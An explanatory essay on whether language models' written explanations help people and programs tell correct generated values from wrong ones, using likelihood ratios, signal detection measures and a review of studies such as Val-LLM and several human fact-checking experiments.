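# Using a language model's explanations to check the data it generates

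## When an explanation counts as evidence that an answer is correct

Companies and researchers use large language models to fill gaps in tables, label texts, decide whether two records describe the same product or person, and extract facts from documents. Some of the values the models produce are wrong, and they look just like correct ones. Checking every value by hand would take most of the labour the model saved, and some columns have no reference data to check against. A common remedy is to ask the model for an explanation giving reasons for each value, and to have a person or a second program read it, in the hope that wrong values will come with bad reasons. Researchers have tested whether they do in several settings, and understanding the results requires a few definitions and some arithmetic.

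*Val-LLM* (Sachdeva, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) presents software for inspecting tables that a model has filled in, and demonstrates it with a fictional stock analyst. One column of her table scores companies for innovation on a scale from -10 to 10. The model gives Amazon 9.5, with an explanation that begins "Significant advancements in e-commerce", but the analyst had given it -4.0. (Sachdeva and colleagues planted the disagreement for the demonstration, and Amazon has no true innovation score that could settle it.) From the explanation she learns roughly which achievements the 9.5 might refer to, and that could make her rethink her own score. She learns much less about whether 9.5 is right, because the same few words would fit a 6 equally well, and a model that had arrived at 9.5 by accident could easily have written them.

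### Correct, plausible, consistent, faithful

A generated value is one item of structured output, such as a cell or a label. It is correct when it matches the ground truth, the answer that whoever scores it takes as right. An explanation's plausibility is how convincing a reader finds it, whether or not it is true. Its consistency is how well it agrees with its own value, with the explanations of similar items, or with other explanations the model produces for the same item on further attempts. Its faithfulness is how well it reports what led the model to the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility because many papers had conflated the two. In research on hallucination (a model's invention of false content), "faithful" often means true to the input text instead, a confusion that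 *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) tries to clear up. For explanations, the sense that matters is faithfulness to how the model reached its answer.

A plausible explanation can accompany a wrong value. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, reproduce an example in which a model had to judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. It answered yes, with the explanation that throw-ins are common and a skilled player may well take one. When the two answer options were swapped, it answered no, with the explanation that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throw-ins and Silva is a midfielder. Someone who never watches football could accept either explanation, but a fan would know that goalkeepers rarely take throw-ins. Plausibility therefore depends on the reader. Herrewijnen,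 Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, make the same point about medicine, where technical vocabulary may convince a layperson while a doctor sees the flaw in the argument.

An answer can follow from its explanation, and stay the same when the question is repeated, but still be wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Every problem appeared with and without a "red herring", an irrelevant passage that doesn't change the solution. On the versions that asked for an explanation, the passage cut accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1%. But the share of answers that a grading model judged to follow from the reasoning shown fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%. On average, the answers also didn't become noticeably less stable over five repetitions.

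Akimitsu's figures do not fully support the conclusion that nothing within the response reveals the error, because they compare two versions of the problems, not right answers with wrong ones. But they do put a limit on how much can be learned from checking whether an answer follows from its reasoning. If 84.6% of answers followed from their reasoning and only 49.1% were correct, then at least 35.5% were wrong and still followed from their reasoning, which is about 70% of all the wrong answers. Even if every correct answer passed this check, passing it would raise the chance that an answer is correct only from 49% to 58%.

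An explanation can also be faithful when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model has to find a company's founding year, takes the year from the copyright line at the foot of the company's website, and says that it did so. The year is wrong, but the explanation is true, and it is useful because it shows the reader the mistake. Akimitsu considers the red-herring derivations faithful in this way, but the experiment did not test whether the written steps produced the answers.

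A model can also give a right value with a false reason. For example, it might answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia because it is the country's largest city, when the largest city is Sydney. Such cases are common in small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analyzed 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with seven or eight billion parameters and found that 50% to 69% of each model's correct answers came with reasoning that fell below the paper's cut-off for soundness. Discarding values because of bad reasoning would have thrown out much of the good data.

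A false explanation can still be faithful, since the mistaken belief about Canberra's size could be what led the model to its answer. An explanation may also be true without reflecting how the model chose. In one example from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), a model has to pick the sentence that defies common sense, and it correctly picks "When you close a door, it can be walked through". It explains that a closed door blocks the entrance, which is true but doesn't show how it made the choice. Researchers can't observe that choice directly, so they use indirect tests of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions of these tests can vary between tasks and models. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) studied three classification tasks and found explanations that largely matched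 human judgement but did not fully follow the model's decision process.

### The likelihood ratio

An explanation is evidence about whether a value is correct only if readers tend to judge explanations of correct values differently from explanations of wrong ones. If they would find it just as plausible when the value was wrong, its plausibility is not evidence that the value is correct, however well the explanation is written.

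Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on this. It is simplest in odds. The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is not, so a 90% chance is odds of 9 (to 1). Then:

odds of correctness after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which a verdict occurs with correct values divided by the rate at which it occurs with wrong ones. If the ratio is 1, the verdict doesn't change the odds that a value is correct.

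Suppose 90% of the values a model generates are correct, and readers find the explanation plausible for 95% of the correct values and 80% of the wrong ones. A verdict of "plausible" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the odds that a value is correct from 9 to 10.7 and the probability from 90% to 91.4%. A verdict of "implausible" has a ratio of 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, which lowers the odds to 2.25 and the probability to 69%. If readers instead found the explanation plausible for only 20% of the wrong values, the ratio for "plausible" would be 4.75, and that verdict would raise the probability to 97.7%.

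| Readers accept | Verdict | Correct values | Wrong values | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of wrong values | plausible | 855 | 80 | 91.4% |
| 80% of wrong values | implausible | 45 | 20 | 69.2% |
| 20% of wrong values | plausible | 855 | 20 | 97.7% |
| 20% of wrong values | implausible | 45 | 80 | 36.0% |

Both sets of readers pass 95% of the correct values, so checking how often correct values come with good explanations would show no difference between them. They differ only in how many wrong values they pass. Wrong values are rare, and a reader who accepts one will usually never find out. In the weaker case, an implausible verdict is worth acting on, but readers reach it for only 65 values, and it catches 20 of the 100 errors. The final percentages also depend on how accurate the model was to begin with. If the model is right half the time, the same ratio of 1.19 raises the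 chance that an accepted value is correct from 50% to 54%.

The test does not require an explanation to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each of its outputs. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. The highlights don't reflect how the system decided, but users do better with them because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct outputs. They meant the example as a warning against treating users' performance as proof of faithfulness, but it also shows that an unfaithful explanation can be good evidence that an answer is correct.

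In practice, the wording of a model's explanations can help predict whether its answers are correct. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) used 30,300 labels that four language models had given to teachers' remarks in mathematics lessons, each with a short reason. A classifier was trained on the words of the reasons alone, without assuming that the reasons were faithful, to predict whether each label matched the one from human coders. It was right 81.1% of the time on labels held back from training. Hedging words such as "might" and "could" were much more common in the reasons for wrong labels. Some of the classifier's accuracy may come from the labels rather than the quality of the reasons. A reason tends to reveal which label the model chose, so if the models get some labels right more often than others, the classifier can improve its predictions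 just by inferring the label.

The test can also use subjective judgements of plausibility. Some researchers hold that explanations, unlike values, can only be judged subjectively, but one can still record these judgements and count how often explanations judged plausible come with correct values.

### Measuring a judge

An acceptance rate mixes up how well a judge tells right from wrong with how easily the judge says yes. Signal detection theory pulls the two apart. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who receive advice from an AI system. They call the share of correct advice that people follow the hit rate, H, and the share of wrong advice that people follow the false-alarm rate, F. Discriminability, written d', is the ability to tell correct from wrong. The criterion, c, is how readily the judge accepts answers of any kind, negative for a lenient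 judge and positive for a strict one:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d' of 0. With few items, a judge may well accept every correct answer, and z of 100% is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) corrects for this by adding half a hit and one trial, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

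The readers who accepted 95% of correct values and 80% of wrong ones have a d' of about 0.8 and a very lenient criterion. Those who accepted only 20% of the wrong ones have a d' of about 2.5. A stricter judge whose d' is still 0.8 might accept 66% of correct values and 34% of wrong ones. If 90% of all values are correct, almost 95% of the values this judge accepts will be correct. However, the judge is no better than the first readers at telling correct values from wrong ones. The improvement comes from rejecting more values, 372 in every 1,000, of which 306 are correct.

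Real judges can be too strict. Across ten datasets in which people received AI advice without explanations, Berger and colleagues estimate that people who disagreed with the advice adopted it 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d' of about 0.4 and a criterion of about 0.6. People mostly kept their first opinion and were only slightly more willing to change it when the advice was correct.

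Some judges give a score instead of a yes or no. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it. A high AUROC therefore does not mean that a score of 0.9 stands for a 90% chance of being correct.

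Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two readers each find 90% of explanations plausible. If their verdicts were independent, they would still agree on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, kappa is 0.5. Kappa is 1 when they agree on everything.

Raters with a high kappa can still be wrong. If one of the weaker readers in the worked example were paired with a second reader who gave the same verdict on every item, kappa would be 1, but both would accept the same 80 wrong values. Raters who had the same training, or who are all swayed by confident prose, will make the same mistakes. In Akimitsu's experiment, a second grading model agreed with the first on 97.6% of 2,750 regraded responses, but the better reason to trust the grades is that the grader was given the verified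 answer. The red herring also did harm on 7,434 responses that were graded by a fixed rule rather than a model.

For some labels, agreement between trained people is nearly the only test of correctness. It is hard to settle whether a teacher's remark counts as "revoicing" a pupil's idea, for example, except by asking trained people to apply the coding scheme. The human coders whose labels Ahtisham and colleagues used as ground truth agreed closely, with a kappa above 0.90. Agreement is not enough to establish a fact such as a founding year, because a hundred people can agree on the year and be wrong.

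### Reasons written before the value, and after it

A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. An explanation can therefore change the value only if the model writes it before the value ("explain-then-predict") rather than after ("predict-then-explain"). Even when the explanation comes second, the request for it may affect the value, because the request is in the prompt from the start. Herrewijnen and colleagues give this possible effect as one of their reasons for doubting that such explanations are faithful.

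The size and direction of the effect vary. In Akimitsu's experiment, adding the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." raised accuracy by about six points. The gain did not differ detectably between problems with and without a red herring. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) covers two older models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which had to support their labels with evidence from the document. This requirement raised GPT-4's accuracy by 7.9 points on one dataset and 5.0 on another, but made little difference on the other three. The order of label and evidence made a significant difference for GPT-4 on three of the five datasets, usually with better results when the label came first. Order made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5.

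*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* found that explanations written before the answer were no more faithful than those written after it, even though they could have influenced the answer. This may be because the models could do the tasks without reasoning in advance. Agarwal and colleagues describe two ways to check whether an answer depended on its explanation. Both change the explanation, either by cutting it short or by inserting mistakes, and test whether the model still gives the same answer. If the answer stays the same in both tests, it probably did not depend on the explanation. Many newer models reason at length on a separate channel before their visible output begins, as 17 of Akimitsu's 38 models did by default. Such a model may have reached the value before it starts writing the explanation, even when the explanation comes first in the table.

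Asking a model for reasons can make its answers more accurate without giving a reader evidence about which answers are correct. Suppose that explaining first raises a model's accuracy from 85% to 90%. The data has fewer errors, but a reader who finds good and bad reasons equally convincing still cannot tell which tenth of the values is wrong. An experiment that compares values generated with and without explanations can therefore show a benefit even if reading the explanations is useless. To measure what the reading adds, the experimenter has to keep the values the same and vary only whether the judge sees the reasons.

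## Tables filled in by a model with a reason for each value

Before building Val-LLM, the same group at the University of Zurich surveyed how people already check tables that a language model has filled in. Their paper, *A Design Space for the Critical Validation of LLM-Generated Tabular Data* (Sachdeva, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), sorts the 19 approaches they found into a grid. The grid's six rows are the kinds of data a check can use: generated values, ground truth, explanations, or any two of these together. Its five columns show how much of the table the check covers. The narrowest check covers one item, such as the happiness score a model has given Luxembourg. A wider one covers many items of the same attribute, up to the whole column of happiness scores. The widest covers relations between attributes, for example whether happiness scores rise with income.

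From these approaches they draw a distinction that they think should shape the design of checking tools. Values are measurable, because a tool can plot their distribution or subtract them from the ground truth. Explanations, on the other hand, require "subjective judgments of plausibility, consistency, and bias". The paper does not work out the three judgments in detail, but for the happiness scores they might look like this:

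| Judgment | One cell | A whole column |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Do the reasons given for Luxembourg's score sound like reasons for happiness? | Do the reasons that keep recurring describe happiness, or do they really describe wealth? |
| Consistency | Does "among the happiest countries in Europe" come with a high score? | Do countries with the same reasons get similar scores? |
| Bias | Does the explanation rest on a stereotype about the country? | Does the model bring up crime for poor countries but not for rich ones with as much of it? |

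Some of these questions need little judgment. A program could find countries with nearly identical explanations and list the pairs whose scores differ most, or count how often the explanations mention crime for rich and poor countries. Bias is very hard to see in a single cell. An explanation that mentions crime in Brazil may be fair, and a reader would become suspicious only after noticing that the model never mentions it for other countries with similar crime rates.

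Few tools use explanations in bulk, however. Ten of the 19 approaches use explanations for single items, and two of those ten also relate explanations to values across many items. (One of the ten, iScore, shows which words the model attended to instead of giving a reason in words.) None uses explanations to study relations between attributes, so nine of the grid's 30 cells are blank. Sachdeva and colleagues write that explanations are "primarily effective" at the level of items, but the grid can't establish this because it records only where developers have used explanations and doesn't measure how well they worked.

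Two more cells, for explanations on their own, describe a task but list no approach that performs it. This is partly due to the rule that an approach using two kinds of data is entered only under the combination, since tools nearly always show an explanation next to its value. Sachdeva and colleagues acknowledge this effect. The rule can't be the whole reason, because several tools appear both under values alone and under values with explanations. Developers probably also see little point in showing people an explanation without the value it explains.

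A more important gap is that the grid has no row for values, explanations and ground truth together. Testing whether explanations help a reader tell correct values from wrong ones requires all three. The reader judges the explanation, and comparing the value with the ground truth establishes whether the value was correct. Only two of the ten approaches relate explanations to ground truth, and one of those is a method for estimating confidence from many sampled explanations. Other overviews also focus mostly on values. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists measures of validity, fidelity, diversity, usefulness, privacy and fairness for generated tables, all of which are calculated on the values.

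### Val-LLM and its six users

Along with each score and explanation, Val-LLM asks the model for a confidence from 0 to 100. The analyst looks up a company she knows and sets her own score with a slider before the software shows her what the model wrote. The software sorts the differences between her scores and the model's into near matches, minor differences and large ones, which help her decide whether to accept the whole attribute. It also groups the explanations for an attribute by topic, so she can compare the scores of companies whose explanations share a topic.

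In the staged Amazon example, the analyst's score of -4 and the model's score of 9.5 are 13.5 points apart on a 20-point scale. She can reconsider her score, or she can read the explanation and perhaps change the prompt. The explanation, which credits Amazon with advances in e-commerce, could show what the model counted as "innovation". If she meant new products in the past year and the model was rewarding Amazon for having changed how people shop, the two scores measure different things, and she should rewrite the column's definition. The explanation would also reveal an obvious mix-up, such as a reason that applies to another company.

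But she could not derive a score of 9.5 even from a complete list of Amazon's inventions, because the scale defines only its two ends, worst and best. The explanation also doesn't show that her -4 was a mistake. Agreement can mislead her too. In the same scenario, she gives the chipmaker NVIDIA a 9.0, finds that the model did too, and trusts the model more. That is reasonable if they reached the score independently, but if both relied on NVIDIA's reputation, the match is weak evidence that the company deserves it.

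Sachdeva and colleagues tried the software on six people from their own academic network who were familiar with language models and interested in stocks. After a short tutorial, the participants explored the software, did set tasks in each view, filled in questionnaires and gave interviews. On average, they rated its usability at 75.8 out of 100 (individual scores ranged from 55 to 92.5) and its usefulness at 4.67 out of 5.

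One participant said that the explanations seemed "high-level" and did not actively use them, and two others partly agreed. Participants instead valued scoring a company before seeing the model's score. Three of the six named the view that lets them do this as the most useful, and five said that it made them want to ask the model for new values. One said that it reduced bias, which makes sense because someone who has already read a fluent case for 9.5 may find it hard to come up with an independent number. However, the method works only for companies that the user knows well, where the user needs the model least.

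The study measured whether people could use the software and whether they liked it, not whether it helped them find errors. The tasks included finding the attribute most strongly correlated with another. The study didn't count how many wrong values participants caught, or compare people who saw explanations with people who did not. The complaint that the explanations were "high-level" is fair if the others resembled Amazon's, but complaints from six people can't establish that explanations are useless for checking. The question is also open for related tools. *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a study of the charts and tables that companies use to follow their business, suggests linking each displayed value to its source data and calculations, but leaves to future research whether this helps people find errors.

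### A subjective verdict can still have a hit rate

Judgments of plausibility are subjective in that they depend on the reader. One reader may accept an explanation that another rejects, even though neither has misread it. They can still be right or wrong, so an experimenter can compare each reader's judgments with known answers.

Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Discriminator*, did this for another impression, whether a table looks real. They showed judges 20 rows at a time, from either census data or a synthetic imitation, and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating. The models also had to give their reasons. Each judge's score was the share of real tables or the share of synthetic tables that the judge identified correctly, whichever was lower. A judge who calls everything real therefore scores 0, however many real tables there are.

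Two human annotators scored 66.4% together over 240 trials, so an impression that neither of them could have fully justified was right well over half the time on both kinds of table. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, called 98.3% of the tables from one census dataset real. It was right 51.9% of the time on that dataset, mainly because about half of the tables were real. On the other dataset it called every table synthetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 50 verdicts on the first dataset and got all of them right, but on the second it often failed once it also received summary statistics. (The samples are small, because more than 90% of the planned requests for the first dataset failed.)

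The confidence figures are a reason to be cautious with tools like Val-LLM, which ask the model for a confidence with every value. Both annotators were more confident when they were right. One averaged 62.3 when right and 53.6 when wrong, and the other averaged 58.9 and 50.5. The models' average confidence was between 82% and 99% whether they were right or wrong. Newer models may do better, and filling in a table is a different task, but a user should test the confidence column before relying on it.

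The models also gave different kinds of reasons. Llama listed features such as skewed capital gains, which are just as typical of the real data and so aren't evidence either way. Gemini usually named one contradiction, such as a row that gave tenth grade the education code 4 instead of 6. This difference matters for explanations generally because anyone can check a contradiction like that without relying on how persuasive the explanation sounds.

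The same design would work for explanations of table cells, given a sample of cells with known answers. The main difficulty is that wrong values are scarce. If the model is right 90% of the time, a sample of 200 cells contains about 20 errors. If readers accept 12 of those 20, the best estimate of their false-alarm rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If they also accept 95% of the correct values, the likelihood ratio of "plausible" could be anywhere from about 1.2, which is nearly worthless, to 2.4.

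The experimenter could get more errors by planting them, asking the model to justify values known to be wrong. That gives a more accurate count, but the model may explain a planted error differently from one it made itself. Sampling more cells until enough natural errors turn up takes longer but avoids this problem.

The results also apply only to similar tables and judges. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a review of systems that draw findings from tables, describes automated judges that were highly accurate on simple descriptive questions. It also cites an earlier experiment in which automated judges agreed with human experts only 67% of the time on more complex questions. There is no reason to expect human readers of explanations to be equally good at everything either.

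Measuring values can involve judgment too. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (2026), which tests how well models fill in missing cells, rows and columns, scores the results by exact string match and by having a second model judge whether two strings mean the same thing. The exact match is objective, but it will mark "USA" wrong if the answer is "United States". In the design space, ground truth includes values that are only "assumed to be true", such as those that users supply from their own knowledge, so the analyst's -4 for Amazon counts as ground truth. The software can compute the 13.5-point gap exactly, but both values are opinions.

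Some explanations involve hardly any opinion. *Auto-Fill* (2026), which presents a method for predicting missing cells, includes a table of team rankings in which one column has a 1, a 2 and an empty cell. Every other column contains 1, 2 and 3 exactly once, and "NR" in the remaining cells. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 identifies this pattern and infers that the missing value is 3. A reader can check the pattern against the columns and accept the 3 without trusting the model. Unlike Amazon's, this explanation refers to a pattern the reader can see, and the pattern allows only one value.

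### Columns without a right answer

Nobody can look up Amazon's innovation score, and a model may also have the least to go on when filling in columns like this. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) warns that models tend to invent values when the context is unfamiliar or insufficient. While building Val-LLM, Sachdeva and colleagues similarly noticed that when the definition of an attribute was imprecise, the model fell back on associations between words and produced scores that were not comparable with each other. Small changes to the prompt could also shift the results. They warn of "spurious precision", and the half point in 9.5 looks like a good example of it.

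The analyst could replace "innovation" with something that has a correct value, such as the number of patents granted last year or the share of revenue spent on research. Neither is quite what she meant, but she can check a sample of the model's answers against the correct values and measure whether the explanations help.

If she wants to keep the broader idea, she could have several analysts separately score fifty companies under written rules, without seeing the model's output, and treat their average as the ground truth. If the analysts give Amazon 6, 6.5 and 7, the model's 9.5 is wrong by the standard she has chosen, and it makes sense to ask whether readers of its explanation would notice. If they give it -4, 3 and 9, there is no correct score, even to within a few points. A plausibility verdict then has no hit rate, because there are no correct and wrong values for it to distinguish.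 This problem comes from the values themselves, so it is odd to call them measurable and only the explanations subjective.

Without agreed answers, she can find some faults. She can look up the facts in an explanation, and if it credits Amazon with another company's invention, she has a good reason to ask again. She can also request the same score twice. If the model returns 9.5 and then 6, at least one score is off by more than a point, however innovation is defined. Passing these checks proves much less than failing them, because a model can repeat a bad score and support it with true statements.

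The analyst can also use Val-LLM to test the column as a whole, by sorting stocks into buy, hold and sell with the generated attributes and comparing the result with reliable labels. In the usage scenario, a classification based on the existing attributes and the generated ones she had accepted matches the labels for 73% of stocks. She would also have to run the classification without the generated attributes to see what they add. Even if they clearly improved the result, she could conclude only that the column carries some information. It could still contain many bad scores, and the test would not use the explanations for them.

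### When plausible is good enough

A model that fills gaps can produce "plausible yet incorrect imputations", in the words of *Empowering Tabular Data Preparation with Language Models* (2025), a survey of such methods. In data about real things, these are errors. Synthetic data describes people who don't exist, so there are no true values to compare with, and its makers often aim for plausibility instead.

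*ESL-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems answer questions about health records, using records for 100 invented people that cover one to five years each. A language model generates events, such as taking up jogging, and sets how much each event changes measurements like resting heart rate. It has to write out its medical reasoning before it gives the numbers. A conventional simulation then produces the daily readings. Li and colleagues report that leaving out the reasoning led to more changes in the wrong direction, such as heart rate variability rising after a bad night's sleep when it should fall, but they give no figures.

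Clinicians reviewed a sample of these effects and judged whether the direction, rough size and timing were medically plausible. The paper says that the share approved by humans is evidence of plausibility "without requiring point-level accuracy", but doesn't report that share. Even 95% would be hard to interpret without separate approval rates for right and wrong effects. The reviewers would probably reject an effect in the wrong direction, but it is much less clear whether they would object to a drop in heart rate of ten beats a minute where three was realistic. Adding some deliberately altered effects to the sample would have shown whether they noticed such errors.

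This matters little for the benchmark. The questions ask which events changed a measurement and by how much, and a program calculates the answers from the recorded effects. If jogging is recorded as lowering an invented person's heart rate by ten beats, the benchmark treats that as true for that person. Li and colleagues claim no more than this, and warn against reading the numbers as real clinical effects. It would be dangerous to use the data for another purpose, such as training a system to give medical advice, and rely on the clinicians' approval as a guarantee of quality.

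### Checks that ignore the model's reasons

Some methods check generated data without using the model that produced it. *Finding Support for Tabular LLM Outputs* (Fan, Shraga and Miller, 2024) describes a method that searches a large collection of existing tables for support for each generated value. The method scores each value by how much support it has and suggests a replacement when there isn't enough. This works for founding years and populations, but it can do little for values that no existing table contains, such as an innovation score.

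Rules about how columns fit together can be checked without outside data. The contradictions that Slokom and colleagues collected would make good rules of this kind. In their census data, each level of education has one code, so a program can flag every row where the two don't match. One generator they tested also produced data in which 4.5% of people were both "Never-married" and "Husband". A language model or a human annotator may be the first to notice such a rule, but a program can then apply it without any explanation. These rules catch only impossible rows, so they will miss a wrong age that fits the rest of the row.

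*CasualSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) goes further by taking the choice of values away from the language model. A causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on others, generates the values for a patient or a customer. The language model only turns them into text, such as a clinical note. A second program then extracts the values from the text and compares them with the originals. If the note contains "no fever" but the record has a temperature of 39°C, the language model gets a message about the mismatch and tries again, up to ten times.

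The extra check was necessary. In one experiment, 99% of the values in the finished texts matched the originals with the full method, 66% without the feedback and 45% without any check. The prompt also makes the model list the required facts before writing, and without that step the figure was 76%. The written reasoning therefore improved the output, but the method chose what to keep by comparing values, so nobody had to judge whether the reasoning was convincing.

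The errors tended to be plausible. On a simulated network of intensive-care measurements, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced 82% of typical combinations of values at the first attempt but only 18% of unusual ones. After up to ten attempts, the rates were 99% and 88%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the initial gap to the model's expectations from training. For example, a model told to describe someone with a high income and low spending may give the person high spending instead. A reader who checked the first drafts for plausibility would have had trouble with these cases, since the wrong version sounds right. Rejecting the failures outright would have removed unusual patients from the data, so the method keeps the values and rewrites the text.

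Cheng and colleagues also tested the checker on 500 texts that people had judged by hand. For free-text variables, the checker uses another language model to score whether the text supports the intended value. At the standard threshold, 96.1% of the texts it accepted were correct, and it accepted 96.3% of the correct texts. At a stricter threshold, 99.8% of the accepted texts were correct, but it accepted only 78.2% of the correct ones. ESL-Bench gives an approval rate without equivalent figures.

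The comparison shows only that the text matches the causal model. Experts can supply that model, or a program can infer it from data, and either can get it wrong. On the intensive-care network, one common inference method made 12 errors in a graph with 46 connections when learning from 1,000 records. A patient generated from a faulty graph would pass every later check, because the checker compares the note only with the values it was given.

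## People deciding whether to accept an explained answer

Companies that ask a model for explanations usually expect someone to read them and decide which outputs to keep. The Val-LLM trial did not count how many wrong values its six users caught. Other researchers have measured how well people catch errors by giving them a mix of right and wrong answers, varying what comes with each answer, and recording which ones they accept.

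### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims such as "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons". Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia and tried to make them hard to check. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true. The participants were split into five groups of 16, and one group saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw either ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, a ChatGPT explanation with a verdict of true or false, both of these, or two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing for the claim and one against it.

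ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly when ChatGPT was right and when it was wrong, including people who never saw its verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
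| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people with explanations were right 74% of the time and people with passages 73%. Reading the explanations took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. But people with explanations accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have been right about 78% of the time.

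The readers had some ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, with a d' of about 0.7. The people who saw only the claims agreed with ChatGPT's unseen verdict 61% of the time when it was right and 51% when it was wrong, a d' of about 0.3. But nobody in the experiment saw a verdict without reasons, so the verdict alone could explain the improvement.

Showing people explanations both for and against the claim corrected many of their errors where ChatGPT was wrong, but lowered their accuracy by 14 points where it was right. Their d' was about 0.8, hardly better than with a single explanation, so the main effect was to make them defer less to ChatGPT. ChatGPT could argue for a false claim as smoothly as for a true one. In one explanation, it supported the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins by simply stating that he did. In the opposing explanation, it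 correctly ranked him fifth. A reader who knew nothing about baseball had to guess which ranking was false.

The ChatGPT of 2023 ran on GPT-3.5. Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so readers see wrong explanations less often, but we can't infer from this how they will react when they do see one.

### More acceptance, and a little more discrimination

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to checking a generated table, in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. A model extracted five facts, such as the study's location and main finding, from each of three articles about threatened animals. The researchers then swapped in plausible wrong answers, so that 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. Participants marked each answer correct or incorrect using the full article, three retrieved passages, or a model's explanation without the article.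 Each group had 54 people.

People took 25 seconds per answer with explanations, 33 with passages and 46 with the article. They judged 81% of answers correctly with explanations, 83% with passages and 86% with the article, but these differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. People with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were correct. Combined with the accuracy figures, this implies that they caught about 40% of the errors, compared with 81% for people with passages and 74% for people with the article. If a company had kept only the accepted answers, 21% of its table would have been wrong with explanations, 9% with passages and 11% with the article.

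Yet d' was almost the same in all three groups, at 1.8 to 2.0. The people with explanations were about as good as the others at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their criterion for accepting an answer was far more lenient. They may also have had some unintended help, because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, but it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. The explanations lowered accuracy mostly in fields that needed a list or a summary. For simple fields such as a location, accuracy did not differ between the groups.

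Irons and colleagues compared explanations with source text. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared them with a bare answer, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Some groups also saw the model's reasoning trace (the working it writes before answering), a summary of the trace, an explanation written afterwards to support the answer, or one with arguments for and against it.

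*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 308 people and twelve obscure yes-or-no questions. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. The next table compares the three experiments. The d' values are calculated from group averages, and the acceptance rates for Irons and colleagues are calculated from their overall figures.

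| Experiment | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | full article | 91% | 26% | 2.0 |
| | passages | 84% | 19% | 1.9 |
| | explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.8 |
| Palod and colleagues | nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.2 |
| | explanation in favour | 74% | 58% | 0.4 |
| | arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |
| | reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.6 |
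| Kim and colleagues | nothing | 67% | 78% | -0.3 |
| | explanation | 78% | 83% | -0.2 |
| | sources | 73% | 68% | 0.2 |
| | explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.1 |

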